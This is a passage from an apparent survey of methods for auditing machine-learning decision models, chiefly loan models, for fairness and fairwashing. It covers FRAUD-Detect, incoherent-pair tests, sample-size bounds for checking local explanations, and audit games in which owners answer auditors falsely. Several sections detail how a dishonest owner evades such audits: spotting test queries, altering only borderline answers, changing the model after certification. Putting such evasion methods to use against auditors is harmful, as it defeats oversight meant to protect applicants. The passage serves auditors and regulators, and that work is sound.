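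FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shamsabadi and colleagues built on this result, measures that difference. The auditor needs the complainants' data, including which group each belongs to, the decisions they received, and a way to run the surrogate on their records. For each group she computes four rates, T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F. She then compares the two lists, C_a and C_b, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

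score = Σ C_a,i · ln(C_a,i / C_b,i).

The sum runs over the four rates. The score is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. If it exceeds a threshold the auditor chose, she treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The table applies the formula to two invented surrogates for the model that approves 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners. The first figure in each pair is for northerners.

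| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| T | 90%, 90% | 80%, 95% |
| F | 10%, 10% | 5%, 20% |
| Surrogate's approval rates | 58%, 42% | 50%, 50% |
| Surrogate's gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Fidelity | 90%, 90% | 86%, 86% |
| FRAUD-Detect score | 0 | 0.23 |

Each surrogate has the same fidelity in both districts, so comparing fidelity between districts would flag neither. FRAUD-Detect distinguishes them because the second surrogate's mistakes mostly go against northerners and in favour of southerners.

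### Where to set the threshold

Shamsabadi and colleagues advise setting the threshold just above the score that honest error would produce. With a higher threshold, an auditor accuses fewer honest owners but misses more dishonest ones. They tried the method on four types of model and two types of surrogate, logistic regression and decision trees, with ten random splits of each dataset. The datasets were COMPAS (the same Florida recidivism records), Adult Income, and Bank Marketing, which records whether a Portuguese bank's customers took up a deposit offer. They divided the bank's customers by age.

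The score generally rose with the degree of fairwashing. In one case on COMPAS, halving a decision tree's gap quadrupled the score. But scores differed greatly between datasets. The next table gives the range of average scores across models and surrogates at two degrees of fairwashing, 5% and 50%.

| Dataset | Score at 5% | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Adult Income | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
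| Bank Marketing | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

No single threshold suits all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 would catch even very mild fairwashing on COMPAS and Adult Income but would usually miss heavy fairwashing on Bank Marketing. The Bank Marketing models had gaps of only 7 to 10 points, which may be why mild and heavy fairwashing scored almost the same there. A regulator would need to calibrate the threshold on honest surrogates for the same kind of model and population, and she would have to build those surrogates herself or get them from someone other than the bank.

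### What the test needs from the owner

FRAUD-Detect requires little cooperation from the model owner. The owner has to supply the surrogate, which a regulator may be able to demand, but can keep the model itself secret. The decisions come from the complainants, who received them before the audit began, so the owner cannot change them to influence the audit.

However, people who got their loan rarely complain. If everyone in the complaining group was refused, the auditor has no approvals from which to calculate T and can compare only F. Shamsabadi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a random sixth of each dataset as the complaining group. They did run into a related problem, because the score becomes infinite if a rate in the smaller group is zero, which can happen by chance when a group has few people.

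An auditor with the inputs for FRAUD-Detect can also compute the model's approval gap among the complainants directly, since she has their decisions and knows their groups. If the gap is 20 points, it remains 20 points even if a surrogate shows none. Bordt and colleagues likewise advise setting explanations aside and testing decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues go further because they want to distinguish deliberate fairwashing from accident. A difference between the model's gap and the surrogate's is not enough to do this when honest surrogates can also understate the gap. Their test is therefore most useful to a regulator who has already found a gap and wants to know whether the bank tried to hide it.

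### An owner who knows about the test

Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered an owner who knows about FRAUD-Detect and looks for a surrogate that will pass it. On COMPAS, with a threshold of 0.2 and a model whose gap was 21.4 points, the owner could still present a surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap the owner could show to 10.7 points.

They count this as a success because an owner who evades the stricter test still shows a gap of more than 10 points, but that owner has hidden half of the real gap. On COMPAS, a threshold low enough to restrain an informed owner would also flag owners who had hidden almost nothing, because every combination of model and surrogate had an average score above 0.1 with only 5% fairwashing. The experiment covered only logistic regression surrogates. On Adult Income, the researchers' search did not reach the smallest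 possible gap, so an owner with a better search might hide more.

FRAUD-Detect is thus better at raising suspicion than at clearing an owner. Hinns and colleagues similarly say that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate.

### When there is no surrogate to check

An owner can avoid such tests by giving each applicant a counterfactual explanation instead. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her, truthfully, that she would have got it with 10,000 more in income and two more years of work, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change fewer features, so it should have given her the one that changed only her sex.

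Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the owner's own rule. They found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not tell cherry-picked explanations from honest ones. An auditor can look for a pattern in a surrogate's mistakes because the surrogate makes a prediction for every applicant, but a single true counterfactual contains no mistakes to find. Hinns and colleagues therefore also favour setting the procedure in advance.

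An auditor who can query the model can also build her own surrogates. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for language models that assign scores, such as how toxic a comment is. It measures a different gap, in how well the model ranks cases from two groups. The auditor looks for two surrogates that fit the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap and one with the smallest. Their gaps are the upper and lower bounds on the model's gap. She then queries the model on the cases where the two surrogates disagree most, and repeats the process to narrow the range. A dishonest owner can hide a gap by choosing a favorable surrogate, while the auditor compares surrogates to see how uncertain she still is about the gap. Like other black-box tests, the method fails if the owner gives the auditor false answers.

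## Checking explanations by collecting many decisions

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares people who deal with an AI system over the internet to someone turned away from a nightclub, who usually has only the bouncer's word for the reason. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin color will not admit it, because that is illegal, and will name something harmless instead, such as their shoes. A bank's applicant is in the same position, but the bank makes thousands of decisions, and applicants can compare the decisions and explanations they receive.

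### Why one explanation can't expose a lie

Le Merrer and Trédan hold explanations to a strict standard. If the bouncer says he refused someone because of her white shoes, he must refuse everyone who wears white shoes. She can check that her shoes are white and that he refused her, but not how he treats everyone else.

Suppose the bank's features divide into legitimate ones, such as income, and forbidden ones, such as sex. A rule is innocent if it uses only the legitimate features. For any refused applicant, some innocent rule also refuses her, such as the rule that refuses everyone whose legitimate features exactly match hers and approves everyone else. The bank can explain its decision with an innocent rule, and nothing in her own case will contradict it.

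Exactly half of all innocent rules refuse her, because reversing every decision of an innocent rule that refuses her gives an innocent rule that approves her, and vice versa. With three yes-or-no legitimate features, there are 8 possible profiles and 2^8 = 256 innocent rules, of which 128 refuse her.

Each decision on someone with a new legitimate profile halves the number of innocent rules that fit. A second decision cuts the 128 rules to 64, and a third cuts them to 32. After decisions on all eight profiles, only one innocent rule still fits them all. The applicants can rule it out only by finding two people with the same legitimate features and opposite decisions.

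### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. Write f(l, d) for the model's decision on someone with legitimate features l and forbidden features d. An incoherent pair consists of (l, d) and (l, d′) with

f(l, d) ≠ f(l, d′).

The model has an incoherent pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. The two people in such a pair differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions, and a rule that ignored those features would have given them the same decision.

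For the other direction, suppose that no incoherent pair exists. Fix any value d₀ for the forbidden features and define g(l) = f(l, d₀). The rule g is innocent because it depends only on l. Since there are no incoherent pairs, f(l, d) = f(l, d₀) = g(l) for any person (l, d). The model therefore makes the same decisions as an innocent rule, so it doesn't use the forbidden features.

This proof guarantees that an incoherent pair exists among all possible inputs, but there may be none among real people. In the example of the district and the branch, the people of the district are exactly the branch's customers. Suppose the model refuses them because of their district, which is a forbidden reason, while the branch would be a legitimate one. An incoherent pair would then require a customer of the branch who lives elsewhere. No such person exists, so real applicants could pool all their decisions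 without finding a pair. A tester who can invent an applicant would find a pair immediately.

If the model instead refuses them by branch, there is no incoherent pair to find. In a revised version of their paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) say they do not consider such stand-ins for forbidden features. Incoherent pairs therefore show only direct use of a forbidden feature, and an approval gap between districts may remain even when there are no such pairs.

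Applicants also need to know which features the model takes in. Two applicants who seem alike may differ in a legitimate feature that only the bank can see, in which case their different decisions would not prove that the bank's explanations were misleading. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features in Facebook's ad placement system.

### How many pairs a tester needs

Since an auditor usually can't test every possible input, Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often random testing would find a pair. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad credit risks, using a version of the German credit data with 1,000 customers and 24 features. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a feature that combines sex with personal status. The networks learned from data that included these features, but nobody designed them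 to discriminate. Their accuracy was about 77%.

For each network, the researchers set aside 50 customers. They replaced each customer's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49, which made 2,450 altered profiles, and counted how often the network's decision changed. When it did, the original and altered profiles formed an incoherent pair. Changing all four features together produced an incoherent pair in 4.25% of cases on average.

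They then calculated how many pairs a tester must try to be 99% sure of finding an incoherent one. Their counts are higher than the average rates imply. If p is the share of incoherent pairs, the chance that n random pairs are all coherent is (1 − p)^n. The last column gives the smallest n for which this chance is at most 1%.

| Features changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed, recalculated |
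|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The published counts fit a confidence level of 99.9%, with the figures for age and employment swapped. The 2020 version repeats these counts. After correction, testing requires somewhat fewer pairs on average, but networks differ greatly from one another. With all four features changed, the standard deviation across networks was 3.13 points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, about 1.1% of pairs are incoherent. A tester who stopped after 107 pairs would have a 30% chance of finding none, and would need 409 pairs for 99% confidence of finding at least one.

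Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the deception. That is reasonable for one customer with one profile, especially since a bank can limit how many applications she submits. But a regulator could easily submit a few hundred test applications. In another test, the researchers gave one forbidden feature a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This produced incoherent pairs 8.09% of the time, although the bank might notice that some profiles were odd. They acknowledge that a smarter search might find pairs faster than random testing.

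Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a tester submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's group, and the bank approves 60% of the versions from the favored group and 48% of the others. If belonging to the favored group never hurts anyone's chances, the share of incoherent pairs is the difference between the two rates, 12%. A tester then needs 37 pairs for 99% confidence. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.8, the limit in a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to recognise discrimination in hiring. A bank that discriminates more than this, with similar approval rates, would be unlikely to pass a modest paired test if it answered the tester honestly.

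### Pooling decisions among strangers

Applicants who can't submit test applications have to pool the decisions they receive. The 2020 paper compares doing this, without coordinating what each person submits, to collecting a full set of coupons. If there are N possible profiles, all equally common, it takes on the order of N·log N people to see every profile. With 20 legitimate features and one forbidden feature, all yes-or-no, that is roughly 30 million people.

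They need that many only to be certain of finding an incoherent pair. Fewer people can still have a good chance, because it depends on how many pairs match, meaning that both people have identical legitimate features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. In the same example, about one pair of strangers in a million matches. 15,000 people form more than 112 million pairs, of which about 107 match. If 4.25% of matching pairs are incoherent, as in the experiment with all four features, those people have about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

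This advantage disappears as the profiles become more detailed. With 40 yes-or-no features instead of 20, the group would need about 15 million people. An income recorded to the cent may match nobody else's. The group could round members' incomes, but then two people who match might fall on opposite sides of a legitimate cut-off. Members would also have to tell each other, or someone they trust, about their savings and jobs. Le Merrer and Trédan regard this loss of privacy as a serious obstacle.

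### Explanations that cover a region

So far the applicants have used only the bank's decisions. An explanation can make their task easier because it also applies to people who don't match them exactly. If the bouncer tells someone he refused her because of her white shoes, she can contradict him by pointing to anyone who got in with white shoes, whatever else they were wearing. This would show that the stated reason was false, but not what the real one was.

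In practice, explanation methods allow exceptions, so one counterexample proves little and an auditor has to count counterexamples. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions she needs to do this. It defines a local explanation of the decision on person x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region that contains x and g_x is a simple rule that is supposed to give the same answers as the model inside that region.

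Several familiar methods fit this definition. Anchors gives a box, such as "income below 20,000 euros and debts above 10,000", within which the model almost always makes the same decision. The region is the box, and the rule gives that decision for every point in it. Gradient-based explanations amount to a linear rule in a small ball around x, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat LIME in much the same way.

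The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R_x ).

The bank's explanation is that it refuses everyone in the box above. If 200 of 10,000 pooled decisions fall in that box and 10 of those 200 are approvals, the estimated local loss is 5%. The rule's fidelity inside the region is one minus the local loss, or 95% here.

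An auditor checking a whole bank has to summarize many local losses. An average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg have the auditor choose a threshold γ, such as 10%, and estimate the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ.

The difficulty of checking explanations this way depends on the size of their regions. Locality, written λ, is the smallest share of the data that falls inside the region of any one explanation. An explanation whose region contains only the applicant has no local loss, but it gives her no information beyond her own decision. If the region contains everyone, the local explanation becomes a surrogate for the whole model.

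### Why the cost grows as regions shrink

An auditor needs about 140 applicants from the region to measure a local loss of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. To find that many, she must collect about 14,000 decisions if the region contains 1% of applicants, and about 140 million if it contains one in a million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this reasoning into an auditing procedure. The auditor splits her decisions into two parts. For each person in the first part, she looks for people from the second part who fall in that person's region. If there are enough, she counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. She then reports the share of people whose estimated loss exceeds γ. Let ε₁ be the relative error she accepts in the threshold and ε₂ the error she accepts in the reported share. Apart from logarithmic factors, the procedure needs at most about

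1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions. For small regions the second term dominates, and it is proportional to 1/λ.

Their main theorem shows that no cleverer procedure can avoid most of this cost. Write ε for the larger of the two tolerances, both of which must be below 1/48, and take γ below 1/3. For any auditor there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ on which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if she has no more than

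c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

decisions, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. As ε shrinks, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes nearly proportional to 1/λ. The theorem holds for almost any distribution of the data, as long as λ is small compared with the tolerances, and for explanations as simple as a box with a single answer.

The difficulty in proving this is that the auditor might combine scraps of evidence from many regions, even if she has too few people to judge any one of them. The proof constructs cases in which the scraps contain no information. Divide the applicants into small boxes, and let the explanation for every box be that the bank approves everyone in it. In each box the bank secretly refuses a certain share of people. Now compare two banks:

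- At bank A, the refusal rates are 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, each in a quarter of the boxes.
- At bank B, they are about 6.84%, 10%, 10% and 13.16%, again each in a quarter of the boxes.

With a threshold of 9.5%, half of bank A's explanations are bad, compared with three-quarters of bank B's. But the two lists have the same average, average square and average cube, and the probability of any pattern of approvals and refusals among three people in a box depends only on these averages. If the auditor never has more than three people from the same box, both banks are therefore equally likely to produce any evidence she collects, and any estimate she gives must be wrong for at least one of them.

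With a million equal boxes, the auditor needs about 70,000 decisions before she can expect one box to contain four people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use longer lists that agree in more powers, so she needs more people in one box before she learns anything. They obtain the lists as the roots of two polynomials that differ only in their constant term. Longer lists also bring the two banks' shares of bad explanations closer together, so the strongest version of the bound applies to auditors who want precise answers.

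The two bounds agree on how the number of decisions needed depends on λ, but the numbers they give are very far apart. For a locality of one in a million, a threshold of 10% and tolerances of 2%, the constants from the proofs give a lower bound of about 2,100 decisions, while the upper bound guarantees success with 95% confidence only from about 39 trillion. A regulator can learn from these theorems that halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of decisions needed, but she can't use them to decide how many to collect for a particular audit.

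### Three spheres

How small the regions must be depends on the model and the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example of a simple model for which an accurate explanation must have an extremely small region. A third of the data lies on each of three spheres with the same center and almost the same radius. The model approves everything on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everything on the middle one.

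Suppose the bank explains these decisions with a linear rule inside a ball. A straight line out from the center passes through a point the model approves, then one it refuses, then another it approves. A linear rule can change its answer only once along a straight line, so it gets at least one of the three wrong. If the ball covers matching patches of all three spheres, the local loss is therefore at least one third.

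The bank can avoid this only with a very small ball. According to the theorem, any such explanation for a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features the limit is

3^(−19) ≈ 8.6 × 10^(−10),

so a billion randomly drawn decisions would put fewer than one point in the region on average. The bank could give an accurate explanation of this kind or invent one, and an auditor with a billion decisions would usually have nothing to check it against.

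One lemma in the published proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction, but the conclusion still holds for 20 features. With 20 features, the outer sphere's radius exceeds the middle one's by less than a millionth, and the inner gap is far narrower. Any ball that holds more than 3^(−19) of the data therefore covers nearly matching patches of at least the inner two spheres, and usually of all three. If it covers only the inner two, a linear rule can almost never switch its answer within the tiny gap between them, so it misclassifies one point in almost every matching pair.

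The example is artificial, since real applicants don't lie on spheres separated by less than a millionth of their radius. It also depends on the type of explanation, because no linear rule can express this model, although a single sentence about distance from the center would describe it completely.

### Where pooling can still work

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image classifiers to have tiny regions too, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph is of little use for any other. They base this on published examples and did not measure the locality of explanations in actual use.

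They are more optimistic about tables with few features, especially with Anchors, which looks for the largest possible box. Suppose each condition in a box is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. A box with three conditions then holds an eighth of the applicants, so a pool of about 1,100 decisions would supply the 140 people needed for the estimate above. A box with 30 conditions holds about one applicant in a billion. A loan explanation that mentions three features may therefore be easy to check, as long as the bank means it to apply to everyone who satisfies those three conditions.

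A regulator could therefore require the bank to state the region where each explanation applies, and could set a minimum share of applicants that each region must cover. Without this minimum, a bank trying to avoid scrutiny could choose regions too small to check. The minimum would force some honest banks to give less accurate explanations, as in the example of the spheres, but the auditor could measure how inaccurate they were.

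Locality is also pessimistic, because one tiny region is enough to make it small. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail when pooled decisions suffice. In their setting, every person has a fixed neighborhood, and the task is to estimate the share of favorable decisions within each one. For Anchors-type explanations, where the rule always gives the same answer, this share determines the local loss.

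They show that the task is possible with a limited amount of data exactly when two numbers are finite. Each number is the largest possible size of a group of people in which no one lies in another's neighbourhood and one further condition holds. For the first number, the models under consideration must be able to produce every combination of decisions on the group. For the second, each person in the group must have someone in their neighbourhood who gets the opposite decision from the same model. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the sum of the two numbers.

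Many small, separate neighbourhoods make these numbers large, so Bressan and colleagues see their result as support for the earlier negative one. But they also show that small neighbourhoods may matter little overall. If at most k people can be chosen so that none lies in another's neighbourhood, then people whose neighbourhoods hold no more than a share λ of the data make up at most 2λk of the population. With k = 100 and λ = 0.01%, that is at most 2%. Getting these people wrong is acceptable to an auditor who wants estimates that are accurate on average, but an auditor who represents one of them needs to get that person right.

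### Accurate explanations can still say little

An explanation with a low local loss can still mislead. In the example of the district and the branch, "the bank refuses customers of this branch" has zero local loss even if the model uses only the district. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call their test necessary but not sufficient. Pooled explanations also can't show what the owner chose not to present. Hinns and colleagues point out that even an auditor who has the owner's complete stated procedure can confirm only that the explanations follow it. The owner may have tried other models or methods first and left them out.

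The framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP gives neither a region nor a rule that an auditor could compare with other people's decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover SHAP in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, where they instead ask how much an explanation would reveal if it were completely correct.

The analysis begins with all the models the bank might be using. The decision on one applicant rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation counts as informative if it leaves a less complex set of models than the decision alone would. The complexity of a set is how well its models can fit random labels, a standard measure called Rademacher complexity.

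By this test, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and Anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. To prove this for gradients, we can start with any model that fits some random labels as well as possible and change it in a tiny area around the applicant so that it has the reported gradient there. If the area is small enough, nothing changes at the labelled points, so the models consistent with the reported gradient can fit random labels as well as the full set of models could.

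The result is severe because the test is lenient and counts any reduction in complexity as information. But the test also allows the bank's model to be extremely irregular, and a real bank's model may be much smoother. If the auditor knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, SHAP and Anchors become informative. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that owners disclose how simple or stable their models are, or give explanations that hold throughout a region. They find it hard to imagine current local methods being considered appropriate under the EU's AI Act without such additions.

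A dishonest owner could also lie about how simple its model is, so the auditor would have to check that claim. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptographers would develop ways to prove that an explanation is genuine, and *ExpProof* (2025) later provided one for models that stay confidential.

The impossibility results for pooling assume that the auditor can't choose which inputs the model decides on. If she could, she could invent many applicants in a tiny region and compare the model's decisions with the rule, even if few real applicants fall there. She would still need data on real applicants to know how much each disagreement matters. Bressan and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the model exactly may be unable to estimate the averages from limited data, because the averages depend on how people are distributed within each neighbourhood. The invented applicants would also be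 useful only if the bank treated them like real ones.

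## Auditing decisions when the owner knows it is being audited

Direct tests of a bank's decisions work only if the bank treats test applications like real ones, but model owners can often recognise a test. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. Their conference poster for the paper lists other giveaways, such as an interface reserved for researchers, a list of approved internet addresses and an unusual pattern of queries.

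*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found in Japan, which cost less than checking all its advertisers.

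### The audit game

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe an audit as a game between an auditor with black-box access and an owner, here the bank. The bank uses a model h_p for its customers and may answer the auditor with a different one, h_m. The game has three steps:

1. The auditor sends the bank a set of test applications.
2. The bank works out what h_p would decide on each one, changes any answers it likes, and returns the result as the answers of h_m.
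3. The auditor checks whether h_m is fair and whether it is plausible.

The answers are fair if h_m belongs to F, the set of models with no approval gap. They are plausible if h_m belongs to H_a, the set of models the auditor would expect from an honest bank, given what she knows about lending. This is the worst case for the auditor because the bank sees every test application before it answers any.

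The game rests on two assumptions. The first is that the bank's real model is plausible, so the auditor never accuses an honest bank. The second is that at least one plausible model is fair, since otherwise the auditor would know that the bank was unfair without asking.

Under these assumptions, a bank that knows H_a can always look both fair and honest, because some model is both fair and in H_a, and the bank can give that model's answers. The auditor therefore cannot rely on a public dataset or a published model to learn what honest answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that FRAUD-Detect, the test for misleading surrogates, has the same weakness, because the auditor's expectations come from the bank's own decisions.

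### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

The auditor can do better if she knows something the bank doesn't. Suppose she collects records of people who borrowed from other lenders, each with a label showing whether the person repaid. She sends the bank the applications without the labels and counts its answers as plausible if they disagree with the labels less often than some threshold τ:

H_a = { h : L(h, D_a) < τ }.

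Here D_a is her labelled data and L is the error rate. Because the bank doesn't know the labels, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume it looks for a fair set of answers that changes as few of its real answers as possible.

Suppose the bank's real answers are wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases, and it changes 100 answers to hide an approval gap. If those 100 are typical, about 85 were right and become wrong, while 15 were wrong and become right. The error rate rises from 15% to 22%, so an auditor who flags rates above 20% catches the bank. But if the bank changes answers only on borderline cases, where the model is right half the time, the error rate stays near 15% and the auditor does not detect the changes.

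The chance of detection also depends on the labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues represent the plausible models as a ball of radius τ around the auditor's labels, and the fair models as a flat plane at a distance δ from the center. The bank's model starts inside the ball, and the bank moves it straight to the plane. If δ = 0, the labels have no gap and the plane passes through the center. Moving to the plane then never takes the model further from the labels, so the auditor never catches the bank. If δ = τ, the plane only touches the ball, and the auditor always catches the bank. But in that limit no plausible model is fair, so the auditor didn't need the audit.

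Between these limits, the test can wrongly flag honest banks. A bank that really closed the gap for its customers could give exactly the same answers as one that closed it only for the auditor. If those answers disagree too often with the labels, the auditor will call both banks dishonest. The assumption that an honest bank's model is always plausible rules this out in theory, but a regulator would have to choose τ with such banks in mind.

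### How much the owners could hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated these audits on two datasets. On census data from Minnesota, two types of model predicted whether a person had a job, and the researchers measured the gap in favourable answers by race. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, image models predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the researchers measured the same gap between men and women.

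Without a check against labels, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was almost all of the unfairness in their models. The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task and increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. For smile recognition, the gap an owner could hide fell towards zero. In the other three cases, including both census models, owners could still hide part of the gap in the largest audits.

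Models rarely misjudge whether someone is smiling, so an owner's false answers are easy to notice. Employment is harder to predict, so false answers about it look like ordinary mistakes. Loan repayment is also hard to predict, so a bank's regulator should expect results closer to those for employment. The threshold was also strict enough that an honest owner would have failed if its model was slightly less accurate than the best one.

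### Why the choice of queries does not help

A bank can also answer every query truthfully and change its model after the audit. The auditor can resubmit her test applications, so the new model has to give the same answers to those, but it can decide other applications differently.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated how much freedom this leaves the bank. Suppose its models are flexible enough to produce any combination of decisions, and the auditor has tested a share β_a of one group and β_b of the other. The difference between the largest and smallest approval gap that the bank could have afterwards is

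2 − (β_a + β_b).

To see why, take a northern and a southern district. If the bank switches from approving none of the northerners whom the auditor did not test to approving all of them, the northern approval rate rises by 1 − β_a. The same switch in the south raises the southern rate by 1 − β_b. The northern rate minus the southern rate is largest when the bank approves all the untested northerners and refuses all the untested southerners, and smallest when it does the opposite, so the difference can vary by (1 − β_a) + (1 − β_b).

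If each district has 50,000 applicants and the auditor tests 500 from each, the auditor has tested 1% of the applicants in each district. The possible gaps then span 198 points out of a maximum of 200. To narrow the span to 10 points, the auditor would have to test 95% of the applicants in each district.

The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, but not on who they are. For given numbers from each group, a random sample therefore protects her as well as any other choice, even one that picks each query based on earlier answers. This is because, when a model can give any applicant any decision, its decision on one applicant gives no information about its decision on the next.

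Less flexible models give the auditor more protection. In their 2024 experiments, Godinot and colleagues tested a tenth of each of three datasets and tried 500 settings of four types of model. The more easily a model could fit random labels, the more its gap could change after the audit. The most accurate settings were usually not very flexible, so an honest owner would often choose a model that is easy to audit. But in most cases, an owner could switch to the setting hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

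### How far a model can drift after passing

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a bank can always widen its gap after an audit, however well the auditor chooses whom to test. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the bank could reverse to widen the gap. These are the people it refused in the favoured group and the people it approved in the other. If the auditor can test B people and the larger group has s members, the gap can grow by at least

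(N − B) / s.

Suppose the bank approves 60% of 50,000 northerners and 40% of 50,000 southerners. It could reverse 20,000 refusals in the north and 20,000 approvals in the south, so N is 40,000. After an audit of 1,000 people, the gap can still grow by 39,000/50,000, or 78 points, from 20 to 98, compared with 80 points without an audit. The formula is exact for groups of equal size, provided the bank widens the existing gap rather than reversing it.

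When the groups differ in size, the formula understates the danger. With 90,000 northerners, 10,000 southerners and the same approval rates, it gives a minimum of 43 points. The case-by-case calculation in the proof gives 70 points, even if the auditor spends all 1,000 tests on southerners the bank approved. That is 10 points less than with no audit, because each decision she tests in the smaller group has more effect on the gap.

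An auditor who tests only the people whose decisions the bank might reverse gets a distorted picture of the current model. Verma and colleagues therefore also considered audits in which the gap among the people tested must be within a tolerance of the model's overall gap. The next table applies their formulas to the two equal districts. In the last two columns, the auditor must also test equal numbers from each district.

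| People tested | Free choice of whom to test | Tolerance of 20 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 points | 78.6 points | 78.8 points |
| 10,000 | 60 points | 66 points | 67.5 points |
| 20,000 | 40 points | 52 points | 55 points |

A tighter tolerance gives a more accurate report on the present model but less protection against a later one. The figures in the last two columns are minimums, partly because the rule compares only the size of the gap, not its direction. If the audit also had to show the correct district ahead, the last figure would rise from 55 to 63 points.

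These results assume that the bank can use any model. Verma and colleagues also measured drift with logistic regression and small neural networks, and found consistently less than the formulas allow. For logistic regression on the COMPAS recidivism data, very little drift was possible once the auditor had tested more than about 50 people. The worst case is therefore a poor forecast for simple models, but it shows how little a certificate guarantees when the auditor knows nothing about the type of model.

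*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies an easier case, in which the owner tells the auditor about planned changes and she works out which of them would preserve the property she checked. She cannot do this when a bank changes its model in secret.

### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

An auditor can look for false answers by comparing what the bank tells her with what it tells its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* sets out a procedure for doing this:

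1. The auditor submits test applications through the bank's audit interface and measures the approval gap in the answers.
2. She collects real decisions from a source that the bank can't adjust for her, such as the website its customers use.
3. She matches those decisions with the audit answers and counts the mismatches.
4. She compares the count with the number that errors in matching would produce if the bank were honest.
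5. She gives separate verdicts on fairness and honesty, because a bank can fail either test and the two failures may call for different legal responses.

If the two sources record exactly the same information, a single mismatch proves that the bank gave a false answer. Usually the sources record different information. For example, an audit interface may list each applicant's sex while the public site shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex and will sometimes be wrong.

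Let p be the share of cases she matches correctly and γ the share of audit answers that are false. A mismatch arises when she correctly matches a false answer or wrongly matches a true one, so its probability is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

Suppose the auditor compares 200 cases and matches 95% of them correctly. An honest bank would produce about 10 mismatches, while a bank that falsified a tenth of its answers would produce about 28. If she accuses the bank only when there are more than 15 mismatches, she wrongly accuses an honest bank less than 5% of the time and catches the dishonest one more than 99% of the time. If she matches only 75% of cases correctly, the honest bank would produce about 50 mismatches and the dishonest one about 60. To keep false accusations below 5%, she has to allow up to 60 mismatches, and she catches the dishonest bank slightly less than half the time.

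The auditor has to measure p without the bank's help. If the bank persuaded her that only 86% of the matches were correct, she would expect 28 mismatches from an honest bank and see nothing wrong. The paper recommends using censuses or other outside sources.

In a simulation on US income data, the researchers guessed sex from first names with 94.2% accuracy. They report a 70% chance of catching an owner that falsified 32% of its unfavourable answers about women, using 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The formula gives nearly 100% if 32% of all the compared answers are false, so the reported 70% is safer for planning.

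The method fails if the bank also recognises the auditor on its public site. Using decisions that customers received before the audit, as FRAUD-Detect does, avoids this problem.

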